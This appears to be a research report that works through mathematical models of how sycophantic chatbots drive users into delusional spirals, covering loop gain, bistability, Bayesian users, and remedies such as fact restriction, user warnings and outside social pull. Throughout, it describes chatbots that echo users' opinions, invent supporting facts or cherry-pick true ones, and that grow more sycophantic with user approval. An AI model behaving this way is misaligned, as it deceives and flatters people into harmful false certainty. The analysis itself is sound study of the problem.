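Ghosh and colleagues write that sycophantic feedback beyond the threshold traps people in "unshakeable" convictions. Solving their equation for particular gains gives more moderate results. The figures below are this report's calculations, not the paper's, and use r = 0.5, which puts the threshold at a = 1.

| Gain a | Upper level H | Confidence | Depth of the valley |
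|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.76 | 68% | 0.015 |
| 1.5 | 1.62 | 83.5% | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 2.18 | 90% | 1.27 |
| 3.2 | 2.94 | 95% | 5.3 |
| 10.8 | 4.60 | 99% | 65.5 |

A user whose gain is just above the threshold stays close to undecided. Confidence settles at 68% when the gain is 10% above the threshold, and at only 90% when the gain is twice the threshold. Each further step toward certainty takes a larger increase in gain. Reaching 99% requires almost eleven times the threshold, and 99.9% requires a gain of about 72.

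The last column is about the other meaning of "unshakeable", that the belief is hard to dislodge. Ghosh and colleagues picture conviction as a ball on a landscape of height V(H), defined so that the ball rolls downhill at the speed given by dH/dt. Stable levels are valleys, and the depth in the table is the climb from the bottom of a valley to the ridge at H = 0. This depth rises about 87-fold between a = 1.1 and a = 2, which supports their claim that stronger feedback hardens the belief. But just above the threshold, the valley is so shallow that a small disturbance could push the user over the ridge. How long a user stays in a valley of a given depth also depends on random influences, which count as outside input.

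The model probably overstates both the user's doubt and the chatbot's push when the user is nearly certain. The exponential doubt follows from the assumption that probabilities, not log-odds, fade at a constant rate. With r = 0.5 and no chatbot, a user who is 99.99% sure and one who is 99% sure would be 95% and 94% sure after a tenth of a time unit. The more extreme certainty disappears almost at once, which seems wrong for a fixed belief. The model also sets no limit on the chatbot's push, which is about 59 times as strong at 99% as at 68%. If validation were also limited, 99% might be unreachable at any gain.

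Ghosh and colleagues use illustrative parameter values rather than estimating them from conversations. One of their simulations uses a = 2.5, r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.4. Without the evidence term, those values would put the upper level at about 95%.

### Users who lean one way

Few people are exactly undecided about whether they have broken the world's encryption. When r1 and r2 differ, the two stable levels are no longer mirror images, and the second one may not exist. Ghosh and colleagues find the condition by looking at the right side of their equation, g(H), which is the speed at which conviction changes. Fixed points are the values of H at which g is zero. For g to be zero three times, its curve has to turn twice. Setting its slope, a − r2·e^H − r1·e^(−H), to zero gives the turning points

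H = ln[(a ± √(a² − 4·r1·r2))/(2·r2)]

The turning points exist only if a is greater than 2√(r1·r2). Bistability also requires the curve to be below zero at the lower turning point and above zero at the upper one. Otherwise the curve turns without crossing zero again.

The difference between the two conditions is large. In the next table, also calculated here from the published equation, r1 + r2 stays at 1 and the user's scepticism varies.

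| Belief without a chatbot | Necessary gain, 2√(r1·r2) | Gain at which the upper level appears | Confidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.98 | 1.68 | 72% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.66 | 76% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 3.36 | 78% |

As the user becomes more sceptical, the necessary gain falls but the true threshold rises. A modeller who checked only the necessary condition would wrongly conclude that sceptics are the easiest to trap.

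For a sceptical user, the upper level also appears suddenly. In the symmetric case it rises from 50% as the gain increases, but a user who would rest at 20% has no upper level until the gain reaches 2.66, when one appears at 76%. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable level appear together. The user won't necessarily reach the upper level.

A user with r1 = 0.4 and r2 = 0.6 would be 40% sure without a chatbot. At a = 2, the user's confidence has stable levels at 7% and 84%, separated by an unstable level at 61%. Starting from 40%, confidence falls to 7%, because the chatbot echoes doubt as readily as belief. If something first raises confidence above 61%, it rises to 84% with the same chatbot.

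However, harm can occur without bistability. If the rates are reversed, the user leans slightly toward the false belief and would be 60% sure of it without a chatbot. Confidence then rises smoothly with the gain, to 68% at a = 0.5, 82% at a = 1 and 90% at a = 1.5. A second stable level appears only at a = 1.68, when the user is already more than 90% sure. By comparison, the undecided user in the symmetric case would still be at 50% at a = 1. A modest initial lean can therefore matter more than crossing a threshold.

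The printed formula for V(H) omits a term, (r2−r1)·H, that is needed to draw the landscape for unequal rates. The term follows from the equation and appears in the paper's later formula for the distribution of conviction.

### A ceiling in the chatbot's replies

The opposite choice is to let the user's conviction fade at a constant rate and put the limit on the response:

dc/dt = −c + K·tanh(c) + u

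The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(c), is close to c when c is near 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive c and at −1 for large negative c. K is the largest push the chatbot can give, and u is the constant push from elsewhere. Time is measured in units that make the rate of fading equal to 1.

With u = 0, conviction settles where c = K·tanh(c). The response has slope K at zero, so the loop gain there is K and the threshold is K = 1. At K = 2, the curve crosses the diagonal at 0, where its slope is 2, and at ±1.92, where its slope is about 0.17. The user ends up 87% sure of either the belief or its opposite.

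We can use the graph to trace how the loop reaches that level. We start at c = 0.5, read the response from the curve, use it as the next level of conviction, and repeat. This gives the sequence 0.5, 0.92, 1.46, 1.79, 1.89 and 1.91. The steps grow at first and then shrink near the ceiling, as in the higher-start row of the two-level example.

This equation is a special case of a model by Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*. They wanted to improve on the standard account of group opinion, in which people repeatedly average their views with those of others. Averaging has the odd consequence that the further apart two people are, the more strongly they attract each other, and it can lead only to consensus. Bizyaeva and colleagues instead pass the exchange of opinions through a saturating function S. They argue that such functions are appropriate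 because nearly every natural or artificial signalling network has limits on what it can sense and do. For one agent without neighbours, the model is

dx/dt = −d·x + u·S(α·x) + b

Here d is resistance to forming an opinion, u is attention to social influence, α is self-reinforcement and b is outside input. The threshold is u = d/α. Setting d and α to 1 and S to tanh gives the chat equation, with u as K and b as the constant push. The paper's general formula can also describe the user and the chatbot as two agents. If both have the same attention and resistance, respond to each other with unit weight and do not reinforce themselves, the threshold is u = d. The loop gain L is then (u/d)², so the threshold is again L = 1.

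They prove that, in the equations, an agent above the threshold can form a strong opinion without any input, and that the opinion may have little to do with any input it did receive. If people behave the same way, which the proofs don't show, a user's high conviction would be poor evidence that anything persuasive had happened in the conversation.

Bizyaeva and colleagues also distinguish networks with saturated inputs from networks with saturated outputs. With saturated inputs, a user who hears from both a chatbot and a friend adds up their influence before the response levels off, so the friend's objection has little effect once the chatbot has pushed the total onto the flat part of the curve. With saturated outputs, each influence levels off separately, so the chatbot doesn't reduce the effect of the friend's objection.

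The two positions of the ceiling produce different patterns as the gain rises. Both confidence columns below were calculated for this report, for a user with no initial lean and no outside push.

| Loop gain near even odds | Ceiling in the user's doubt | Ceiling in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 68% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 83.5% | 78% |
| 2 | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.3% |
| 10.8 | 99% | 99.998% |

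Near the threshold, the chatbot with limited replies leaves the user less sure than the one with unlimited replies. At high gains it leaves the user more sure, because conviction in the tanh model is then almost equal to K, while in the model of Ghosh and colleagues it rises roughly with the logarithm of the gain. A ceiling on validation does not by itself keep confidence low, because a user who gives each reply enough weight can still become nearly certain.

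The last column depends on an assumption built into K. With both cross-influences written out, the response is g_u·tanh(g_b·c), and L is g_u·g_b. The threshold depends only on L, but the upper level also depends on how L is divided between g_u and g_b. With L = 2, the upper level is 72% if g_u is 1 and g_b is 2, 87% if g_u is 2 and g_b is 1, and 98% if g_u is 4 and g_b is 0.5. Making the chatbot respond more steeply to conviction (raising g_b) moves the user closer to the ceiling, but the ceiling itself changes only with how much the user values the chatbot's strongest praise (g_u).

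*Fast-and-flexible decision-making with modulatory interactions* (Moreno-Morton, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain inside the tanh. Without outside input, the opinion in this model can therefore never exceed 1, however high the agents' attention. If opinion is measured in log-odds, that limit is a probability of 73%. Putting the gain outside the tanh gives a mathematically equivalent model with conviction measured in different units. But if both models use log-odds, they make different predictions, and choosing between them requires data.

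### Indifference as a stable level

Above the threshold, the symmetric models have two stable levels, belief and disbelief. For many users, the two possible outcomes are probably indifference and strong belief instead. The tanh response can't produce this pair when u is zero, because its slope is greatest at even odds. Any response steep enough to create a high level also makes the neutral level unstable.

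Wilhelm (2009), in *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability*, describes a minimal system with four reactions. Two form a positive feedback loop, one filters out small stimuli so that the "off" state can be stable, and one prevents unbounded growth. Biologists had already recognised that bistability requires positive feedback and a response that is more than proportional to its stimulus. Wilhelm argues that it also requires something to prevent unbounded growth. A chat has an equivalent filter if the chatbot answers tentative remarks neutrally, or if the user disregards mild agreement but not lavish praise.

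A filter followed by a ceiling gives an S-shaped response. *Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis* (Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag, 2004) proves that a system with an S-shaped response, in which more input always means more output, is bistable for some range of feedback strengths. The two-level rule is S-shaped, and changing its ceiling shows where its range begins. With a ceiling of 5, the upper level is 4, or 98%. With a ceiling of 4.1, it is 2.5, or 92%. At 3.9 the curve meets the diagonal only at zero, so the upper level disappears abruptly while still high, and every user drifts back to even odds.

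Moreno-Morton and colleagues reach a similar result by letting the influence between agents depend on their opinions. In one example, two agents oppose each other, and the weight of one link grows with the square of an opinion. The neutral state and two strongly opinionated states can then all be stable at the same time. Similarly, a user might pay more attention to the chatbot as the belief strengthens, perhaps while withdrawing from other people.

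They also prove that this extra influence does not change the threshold at the neutral state, because it is negligible while opinions are weak. The higher level therefore cannot be detected from the loop gain near even odds. In the two-level rule that gain is zero, so a researcher who studied only mildly curious users would see every user's belief weaken, even though users who start out surer grow more confident.

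## A user who updates by Bayes' rule: certainty with no ceiling

In the models with a ceiling, fading or doubt always pulls conviction back down. Bayes' rule, which determines how far a belief should move when evidence arrives, has no such pull. A user who follows it perfectly never forgets an argument or grows bored with an idea.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and users who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule. Many of the simulated users became almost certain of something false.

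### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, one answer is true and the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the other 30%.
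2. The chatbot draws two data points, which are like news headlines on the subject. Each one supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully.
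4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports truthfully and at random.

Suppose the user mentions doubts about the flu shot. In the day's headlines, a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would report either one. A sycophantic chatbot would report the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link.

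The chatbot favours neither answer. It keeps no record of earlier rounds, so its self-influence is zero, and a user who voices a doubt is likely to hear support for it. When Brooks voiced his doubts, ChatGPT argued against them.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point.

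With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals almost never happened, though an unlucky run of misleading headlines could cause one. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and the rate rose with π, reaching half of all users at π = 1. At π = 0.8, some users quickly became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, rather than ending up mildly wrong.

At π = 1 the replies contain no information about the world, so by symmetry users split evenly between the two opinions. The paper attributes the opinion each user ends up with to the one they first expressed, which is only partly right. After one supportive reply the user is 60% sure, and in the next round they still state the opposite opinion 40% of the time. Users end up with their first opinion about 74% of the time, according to a calculation done for this report.

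These parameter values are arbitrary choices within a plausible range, and the paper reports that the pattern does not depend strongly on them. For π, it cites measurements of 50% to 70% in leading chatbots as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The point where the drift reverses

The simulations show how often spirals occur but not why the rate rises, which can be worked out from the model's rules. The derivations and percentages from here to the end of the discussion of random invention are this report's additions to the paper.

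Let p be the user's probability for the falsehood and c its log-odds. A data point is 1.5 times as likely under the answer it supports as under the other, so each reply moves c up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.405. A user who starts at even odds reaches 99% when replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those against it by 12, since a lead of 11 gives only 98.9%.

A reply supports the falsehood in two cases. Either the chatbot is being sycophantic and the user has just stated the falsehood, or the chatbot is being impartial and the data point happens to be misleading. The total probability is

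q = π·p + 0.4·(1−π)

On average, c changes by 0.405·(2q − 1) per round. The change is zero when q is one half, which happens at

p* = 0.4 + 0.1/π

When the user's conviction is above p*, they state the falsehood often enough for the echoes to outweigh the honest evidence, and their conviction tends to rise. Below p* it tends to fall, so the fixed point is unstable. At π = 0.5, p* is 60%, so a user who is 55% sure of the falsehood will tend to recover, and one who is 70% sure will tend to become more convinced.

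If π is below 1/6, p* would exceed 100%, so no such point exists. Honest evidence then prevails on average, however sure the user is. False certainty can sustain itself only when π exceeds 1/6.

The next table also shows what would happen if the conversation never ended. Belief moves one step up or down at a time, with a known probability at each level, so the standard method for such random walks gives exact answers.

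| π | p* | Average change in c per round, near false certainty | Users who ever reach 99% | Users who stay certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.081 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | none | −0.032 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | +0.016 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | +0.162 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | +0.308 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | +0.405 | 50% | 50% |

Every user starts at 50%, which is below p* in all but the last row, but many still end up believing the falsehood because of chance in the early replies. At π = 0.5, the first two replies both support the falsehood in about 23% of conversations, and together they raise the user's belief in it to 69%, past the turning point.

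The other 69% of users at π = 0.5 become certain of the truth. Once they are nearly sure, their conviction grows three times as fast as it would with an impartial chatbot, because a sycophantic chatbot echoes true beliefs too. Sycophancy makes these users more confident than the evidence warrants, but their belief is true, so nobody would notice a problem.

### Steady growth

The quantity 2p − 1 is equal to tanh(c/2), so the average change per round can also be written as

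0.405·[π·tanh(c/2) − 0.2·(1−π)]

This closely resembles the earlier model with a ceiling in the replies, −c + K·tanh(c) + u, except that the fading term, −c, is missing. The response still saturates, because a reply can contain only one data point's worth of support. The constant push now comes from the honest evidence and points toward the truth.

The user's self-influence is exactly 1, so the rate of fading is zero. Calculating the loop gain L would mean dividing by zero, so we can't tell whether this loop settles by comparing L with 1. Saturation limits the size of each push, but past pushes never fade, so they add up without limit.

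The user's log-odds grow steadily rather than exponentially. With π = 1, a user who is nearly certain gains 0.405 log-odds in every round, or about 40 in 100 rounds and 81 in 200. In the linear runaway loop, each rise is larger than the one before. On a log-odds plot, the Bayesian user's conviction follows a roughly straight line while the linear model's curves upward, but on a percentage plot both flatten out near 100% and look much the same.

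The user's conviction keeps growing because they count each echo of their own opinion as fresh evidence. Even at moderate sycophancy (π = 0.5), once the user is nearly sure of the falsehood, the odds they assign to it grow tenfold about every 14 rounds.

At π = 0.5, a user who forgot 5% of their log-odds each round would have a ceiling again, at a high level of 94%, where the average change would be zero. If they forgot 10%, there would be no high level, and they would tend to settle at about 87% sure of the truth.

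When a chatbot is biased, a user who forgets some of what it says can be harder to mislead than one who remembers everything. This weakens Chandra and colleagues' argument that their ideal reasoner is an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. Their simulations still show that a user can become certain of something false without lazy or wishful thinking.

### Why spirals appear below the threshold

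False certainty can't sustain itself below π = 1/6, but the simulations still found extra spirals at π = 0.1. This is because the paper counts a conversation as a spiral if the user crosses 99% once, even if they later return to the truth.

At π = 0.1, every user would return eventually. But sycophancy weakens the pull of the honest evidence from 0.081 per round to 0.032 near certainty, so more users cross the threshold during unlucky runs. In an endless conversation, 3.3% would cross it at some point, about four times as many as with an impartial chatbot.

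The weak pull also makes recovery slow. A user who first reached 99% in round 60 would, on average, still be about 97% sure in round 100, when the simulated conversation ends, so a temporary spiral may look the same as a permanent one within a single conversation. It can also do the same damage, since Chandra and colleagues chose 99% as the confidence at which someone might act on a false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

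Below the threshold, more rounds of conversation would eventually bring back a user who has spiralled, but above it, they would make that user steadily harder to bring back.

### A chatbot that invents at random

The simulated sycophant both flatters and makes things up. To separate these effects, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that, with probability π, gives a random reply regardless of what the user has said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

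For this chatbot, the probability that a reply supports the falsehood is 0.4 + 0.1·π. This doesn't depend on p, so there is no feedback from the user's belief to the replies. The average change in c is −0.081·(1−π), which is toward the truth for any π below 1 and is the same size whether the user is doubtful or certain. This chatbot therefore has no threshold. Random invention weakens the evidence and slows learning, but it can't keep anyone in a false belief.

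At π = 0.5, about 9% of users would reach 99% certainty of the falsehood in an endless conversation, compared with 31% for the sycophant. At π = 1, about 23% would reach that level within 100 rounds by luck alone. Given enough time, each of them would move to near-certainty of the truth and back again, indefinitely.

### The same loop with the bias in the reader

Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) analyses a similar loop, in which the source is honest and the reader is biased. The reader receives a series of independent signals about which of two hypotheses is true. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, they misread it as support with some probability. They are unaware of this and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

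In this model, if the bias is strong enough, a person who comes to believe the false hypothesis will on average grow more confident in it, and may stay wrong even after receiving an infinite amount of information. If the bias is mild, further learning corrects the error.

The two models can be compared if Rabin and Schrag's reader receives signals that favour the truth 60% of the time and misreads a contrary signal with probability b. A reader who believes the falsehood then perceives support for it with probability 0.4 + 0.6·b, which exceeds one half when b is above 1/6. The threshold for π is the same, because a chatbot replacing a contrary fact has the same effect on someone nearly certain as that person misreading it.

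Real users may face both biases together. A contrary fact reaches such a user intact only if the chatbot reports it and the user reads it correctly, so false certainty can sustain itself when

(1−π)·(1−b) < 5/6

With π = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the left side is 0.81, which is below 5/6. Either bias alone would be too weak to sustain a false belief, but the two together are strong enough. At least within the model, this supports the argument of Dohnány and colleagues that chatbot flaws cause harm in combination with ordinary habits of mind.

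*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a milder form of sycophancy, in which the chatbot generates examples as though the user's hypothesis were true, rather than choosing the most supportive reply. With the probabilities used above, such a chatbot would support the user's stated opinion 60% of the time and contradict it 40%.

If users voice hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, the average probability given to each hypothesis provably stays the same after every exchange, even as each individual grows more certain. If a thousand users began at even odds, their average belief would remain near 50%, while about half moved toward certainty of the truth and half toward certainty of the falsehood. A survey that reported only the average would miss the chatbot's effect, which appears in the spread of the answers.

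### Restricting the chatbot to true facts

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. In the first, the chatbot must report one of its two data points truthfully, but when it is being sycophantic it may choose the one that better suits the user's opinion. This represents a chatbot that looks up sources and cites them correctly but still aims to please the user.

The remedy reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1. A chatbot can support a false belief by selecting which true facts to present.

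The drift calculation, again an addition to the paper, shows how much the remedy helps. If the user has just stated the falsehood, the sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both data points favour the truth, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. If the user has just stated the truth, the reply supports the falsehood only when both data points do, which has probability 0.4², or 0.16. Then

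q = π·[0.64·p + 0.16·(1−p)] + 0.4·(1−π)

and setting q to one half gives

p* = 0.5 + 0.208/π

This is below 100% only if π exceeds 5/12 (about 42%), compared with 17% when the chatbot can invent facts. At π = 0.5, the share of users who end up permanently certain of the falsehood drops from 31% to about 3%, and even at π = 1 it drops from 50% to about 15%.

These figures depend heavily on the number of facts the chatbot can choose from. The model uses two for convenience. With k facts, at least one supports the falsehood with probability 1 − 0.6^k, and false certainty can sustain itself when π exceeds 0.1/(0.6 − 0.6^k).

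| Facts to choose from | Threshold for π |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 17% |
| Chatbot may invent facts | 17% |

Honesty gives almost no protection when the chatbot has ten facts to choose from. A chatbot that searches the web usually has far more, although many would repeat one another and so wouldn't be independent. Honesty might therefore work better as a remedy for narrow questions with little published evidence than for subjects such as vaccines, where true anecdotes are easy to find for either side.

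### A user who suspects flattery

The second remedy is to warn the user. In the simulations, the informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply they update their beliefs about both π and the question.

On average, these users estimated the chatbot's sycophancy correctly and discounted its replies accordingly. Spirals became much rarer at every value of π, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common from 0.6 upward. Users can detect a very sycophantic chatbot because its replies follow their opinions too closely, whereas a moderately sycophantic one is honest often enough to earn some trust.

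The discounting is easiest to see for a user who knows π exactly, a simpler case than the one in the paper. Suppose this user has stated the falsehood and the chatbot, which may invent facts, agrees. The reply moves their log-odds by

ln[(0.6 + 0.4·π)/(0.4 + 0.6·π)]

At π = 0.5 this is 0.13, about a third of what the unsuspecting user would add, and at π = 0.8 it is 0.04. This user gives far more weight to disagreement than to agreement. A reply that contradicts the user still counts for the full 0.405, because only an honest reply would contradict them.

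If a user updates by Bayes' rule, starts at even odds and has accurate expectations about how sycophantic chatbots are, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. For the informed user in the simulations, this means that the spiral rate, averaged evenly over all values of π, can't exceed about 1%. An impartial chatbot would already produce a rate of 0.8% in an endless conversation. Sycophancy can therefore push the rate well above that baseline only at some values of π, and the rate at other values has to be low enough to keep the average within the limit.

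The remaining increase is small, but Chandra and colleagues argue that it still matters at scale. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

The guarantee also requires the user's expectations to be accurate. The unsuspecting user follows Bayes' rule just as carefully but is certain that π is zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Most people who read a warning probably fall between this user and one with accurate expectations. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

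Ghosh and colleagues are more optimistic about informed users. They give such a user a flattery gain close to zero, which opens the loop. That would be right for someone who ignored the chatbot's agreement completely. The informed user in the simulations has good reason to give it some weight, because some of the agreement is honest and the user can't tell which replies are honest.

### Both remedies together

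Combining the remedies kept spirals rarer than among unsuspecting users at every value of π, but the rate still rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. For the informed user, the chatbot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than the one that could invent facts.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that a chatbot leaves fewer statistical traces when it selects true facts than when it invents facts. The probabilities in their model support this. At π = 1, a chatbot that can invent facts never contradicts the user, so its sycophancy soon becomes obvious. When the user states the falsehood, a chatbot restricted to two true facts still has to contradict them 36% of the time.

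A second reason would apply even if the user knew exactly what the chatbot was doing. At π = 1, an invented confirmation provides no evidence, and a user who knows this ignores it. But a selected true fact is still evidence, because supportive facts are easier to find for a true claim than for a false one. With two facts, the chatbot can find support with probability 0.84 if the user's claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. A supportive fact should therefore raise the user's log-odds by ln(0.84/0.64), or 0.27. The user is right to update on such facts but can still be misled by chance.

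At high π, a chatbot that invents facts leaves warned users near even odds, whereas true facts, even selected ones, usually lead them to the right answer. The extra spirals with true facts are a side effect of replies that contain real information, and they don't show that warned users would be better off with invented facts.

### Sycophancy that grows with satisfaction

All these simulations keep π constant throughout a conversation. Paul Gallacher's *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026) extends the model by letting sycophancy change. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that Gallacher's chatbot grows more or less sycophantic in response to the user's satisfaction, and that this coupling speeds up delusional spirals and can produce sycophancy from within the interaction.

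The formula for p* suggests one way a rising π could do harm. At π = 0.3, the turning point is 73%, so a user who is 70% sure of the falsehood will tend to recover. If agreeable replies please the user and π rises to 0.4, the turning point falls to 65%. The user, still 70% sure, is now above it and will tend to grow more certain. Someone who tested the chatbot at the start of the conversation would have found it safe for this user.

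Whether a chatbot stops being sycophantic also depends on how it learns from approval. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI system that learns from rewards but has a mistaken picture of its environment. In that model, sycophancy can persist as a stable learned behaviour whenever it earns a reward at least half the time, or whenever honesty earns one no more than half the time. Sycophancy could therefore persist even if users rewarded honesty more often, for example by approving of 80% of honest replies and 60% of sycophantic ones. Removing it in that case would require approval of sycophantic replies to fall below 50%.

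## Adding outside input: what shifts the fixed point and what lowers the gain

So far the constant u has stood for everything outside the chat that moves the user's belief. This hides a difference between two kinds of input that people might both call damping. A newspaper article that debunks the idea pushes the user by the same amount however sure the user is, so it doesn't lower the loop gain. A sceptical sister who phones every week has more to disagree with as the user grows surer, so her influence increases with the user's conviction, and this lowers the loop gain.

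### A push and a pull in the linear equations

A steady push changes u. In the earlier settling example, with L = 0.6 and u = 0.2, conviction settles at 1.25. If bad news about the idea takes 0.1 off every turn, u falls to 0.1 and conviction settles at 0.625, a probability of 65%. L stays at 0.6, so the loop still amplifies the next exciting coincidence 2.5 times. A single sceptical remark has less effect because it lowers conviction once without moving the fixed point.

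For a standing pull, let r be the level of conviction toward which outside contact draws the user, and f the fraction of the gap that it closes each turn. The user's equation becomes

c(t+1) = s_u·c(t) + g_u·v(t) + u − f·(c(t) − r)

Collecting the terms in c(t) gives

c(t+1) = (s_u − f)·c(t) + g_u·v(t) + (u + f·r)

The pull therefore does two things. It adds a constant push, f·r, and it raises the user's rate of fading from 1−s_u to 1−s_u+f, so that

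L = g_u·g_b / ((1−s_u+f)(1−s_b))

The next table applies both kinds of input to the earlier runaway example, in which g_b is 0.7 and u is 0.2. The user starts at even odds with no validation.

| Outside input | L | What happens to conviction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Rises without limit |
| Push of −0.1 every turn | 1.05 | Rises without limit, half as fast |
| Push of −0.3 every turn | 1.05 | Falls without limit |
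| Pull of f = 0.1 toward even odds | 0.84 | Settles at 2.5 (92%) |

A steady push can change how fast conviction runs away and in which direction, but it can't make this loop settle. A pull of strength f just over 0.02 brings L below 1, so the loop does settle, but with L so close to 1, conviction settles at an implausibly high level. With f = 0.03, it levels off at 20.

The reference r affects where conviction settles but does not appear in L, so a lower gain makes the user's belief steadier without making it more accurate. For example, regular contact with an immovable believer (r = 3, f = 0.1) lowers L to 0.84, just as contact with an undecided person does, but conviction then settles at 6.25, or 99.8%.

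### People who stay attached to their first opinion

The best-known model with a standing pull comes from sociology. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, wanted a single account of how group members come to conform and how they go on disagreeing. In the first period, outside conditions alone determine everyone's opinion, so Y(1) = XB, where X describes the conditions and B their effects. In every later period,

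Y(t) = α·W·Y(t−1) + β·XB

Y lists the group's opinions, and W records how much each person's opinion counts with each of the others. The discussion has weight α, and the outside conditions have weight β. The outside conditions act again in every period, so if β = 1 − α, each new opinion is a compromise between the latest discussion and the person's initial opinion.

Later versions let people differ in how strongly they hold to their initial opinions. In *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), each person has a susceptibility λ between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 0.9 gives the discussion a weight of 0.9 and their initial opinion a weight of 0.1.

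Suppose that a user and a chatbot express themselves on the same scale and each averages its own last value with the other's, so that s_u + g_u = 1 and s_b + g_b = 1. The loop gain is then exactly 1, and any attachment to the starting opinion lowers it. For example, if s_u = 0.6 and g_u = 0.4, multiplying both by λ = 0.9 reduces the user's self-influence to 0.54 and the chatbot's influence on the user to 0.36, so L is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the general result that if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, even one partly stubborn participant makes disturbances die out.

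That guarantee depends on the averaging. If a chatbot responded to a sustained rise in the user's conviction with a rise more than 28% larger, this loop would cross the threshold again, despite the user's attachment.

In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, the user's starting opinion re-enters in every round, so later replies can never fully outweigh it, as they can the prior of a user who follows Bayes' rule, which counts only once. This protects a user who began as a sceptic, but it would also keep pulling a user who began convinced back towards that belief.

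The source of the attachment matters too. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the anchor need not be the person's initial opinion and may come from the media or other sources. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* notes that outside factors which shaped the group in the past may still be acting on it. A user who seems level-headed by temperament may therefore owe some of that steadiness to family and colleagues, and could become less steady without them.

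### When a push has a lasting effect

In a linear loop that settles, the effect of a push fades after the push ends. Saturation can make the effect permanent. Take the earlier model with a ceiling in the replies, at twice the threshold gain:

dc/dt = −c + 2·tanh(c) + u

With u = 0, the user's belief has stable levels at 1.92 (87%) and −1.92 (13%), and an unstable level at 0. Suppose the user is at 1.92 and a friend starts to object steadily.

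1. At u = −0.4, conviction falls to about 1.35 (79%) and stops there. If the objections end, it climbs back to 1.92.
2. At u = −0.53, the high level and the unstable level meet at 0.88 (71%) and disappear.
3. At u = −0.6, only the low level remains, and conviction falls to −2.58 (7%).
4. If the objections end now, conviction rises only to −1.92. Restoring the old belief would take a push of more than +0.53 in its favour.

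For any push between −0.53 and +0.53, the user's level depends on what it was before. This is called hysteresis, and it means that removing a push does not reverse the change it caused.

The push also has to last. One unit of time is how long conviction would take to fall to 37% of its value without the chatbot or any push. At u = −0.6, conviction takes about 12 units to fall from 1.92 (87%) to 0 (50%). After 10 units it has reached about 63%, and if the friend stops then, it returns to 87%. For about 7 of the 12 units, conviction moves slowly from 77% to 65%, so the friend would have good reason to think the argument had stalled and might stop too early.

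A single remark can push conviction below the unstable level when a steady push alone can't, and a smaller remark is enough while the steady push is acting. Without other input, the remark has to lower conviction by at least 1.92. Under a steady push of −0.4, conviction stands at 1.35 and the unstable level at 0.46, so a drop of 0.9 is enough. Brooks's recovery may have worked this way, with the unanswered warnings as the steady push and Gemini's verdict as the remark, though the model cannot show that it did.

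The push that removes the high level grows quickly with the gain:

| Loop gain near even odds | High level | Steady push that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 63% | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | 78% | −0.21 |
| 2 | 87% | −0.53 |
| 3 | 95% | −1.30 |

Bizyaeva and colleagues prove that their opinion model is extremely sensitive to input near the threshold, and that further away only a large change of input can reverse an opinion. In one of their simulations, a person's attention rises as their opinion strengthens, and the input starts at +1 and is then reversed to −1. The person changes sides when attention is capped at 1, but keeps the original opinion when the cap is 2.5.

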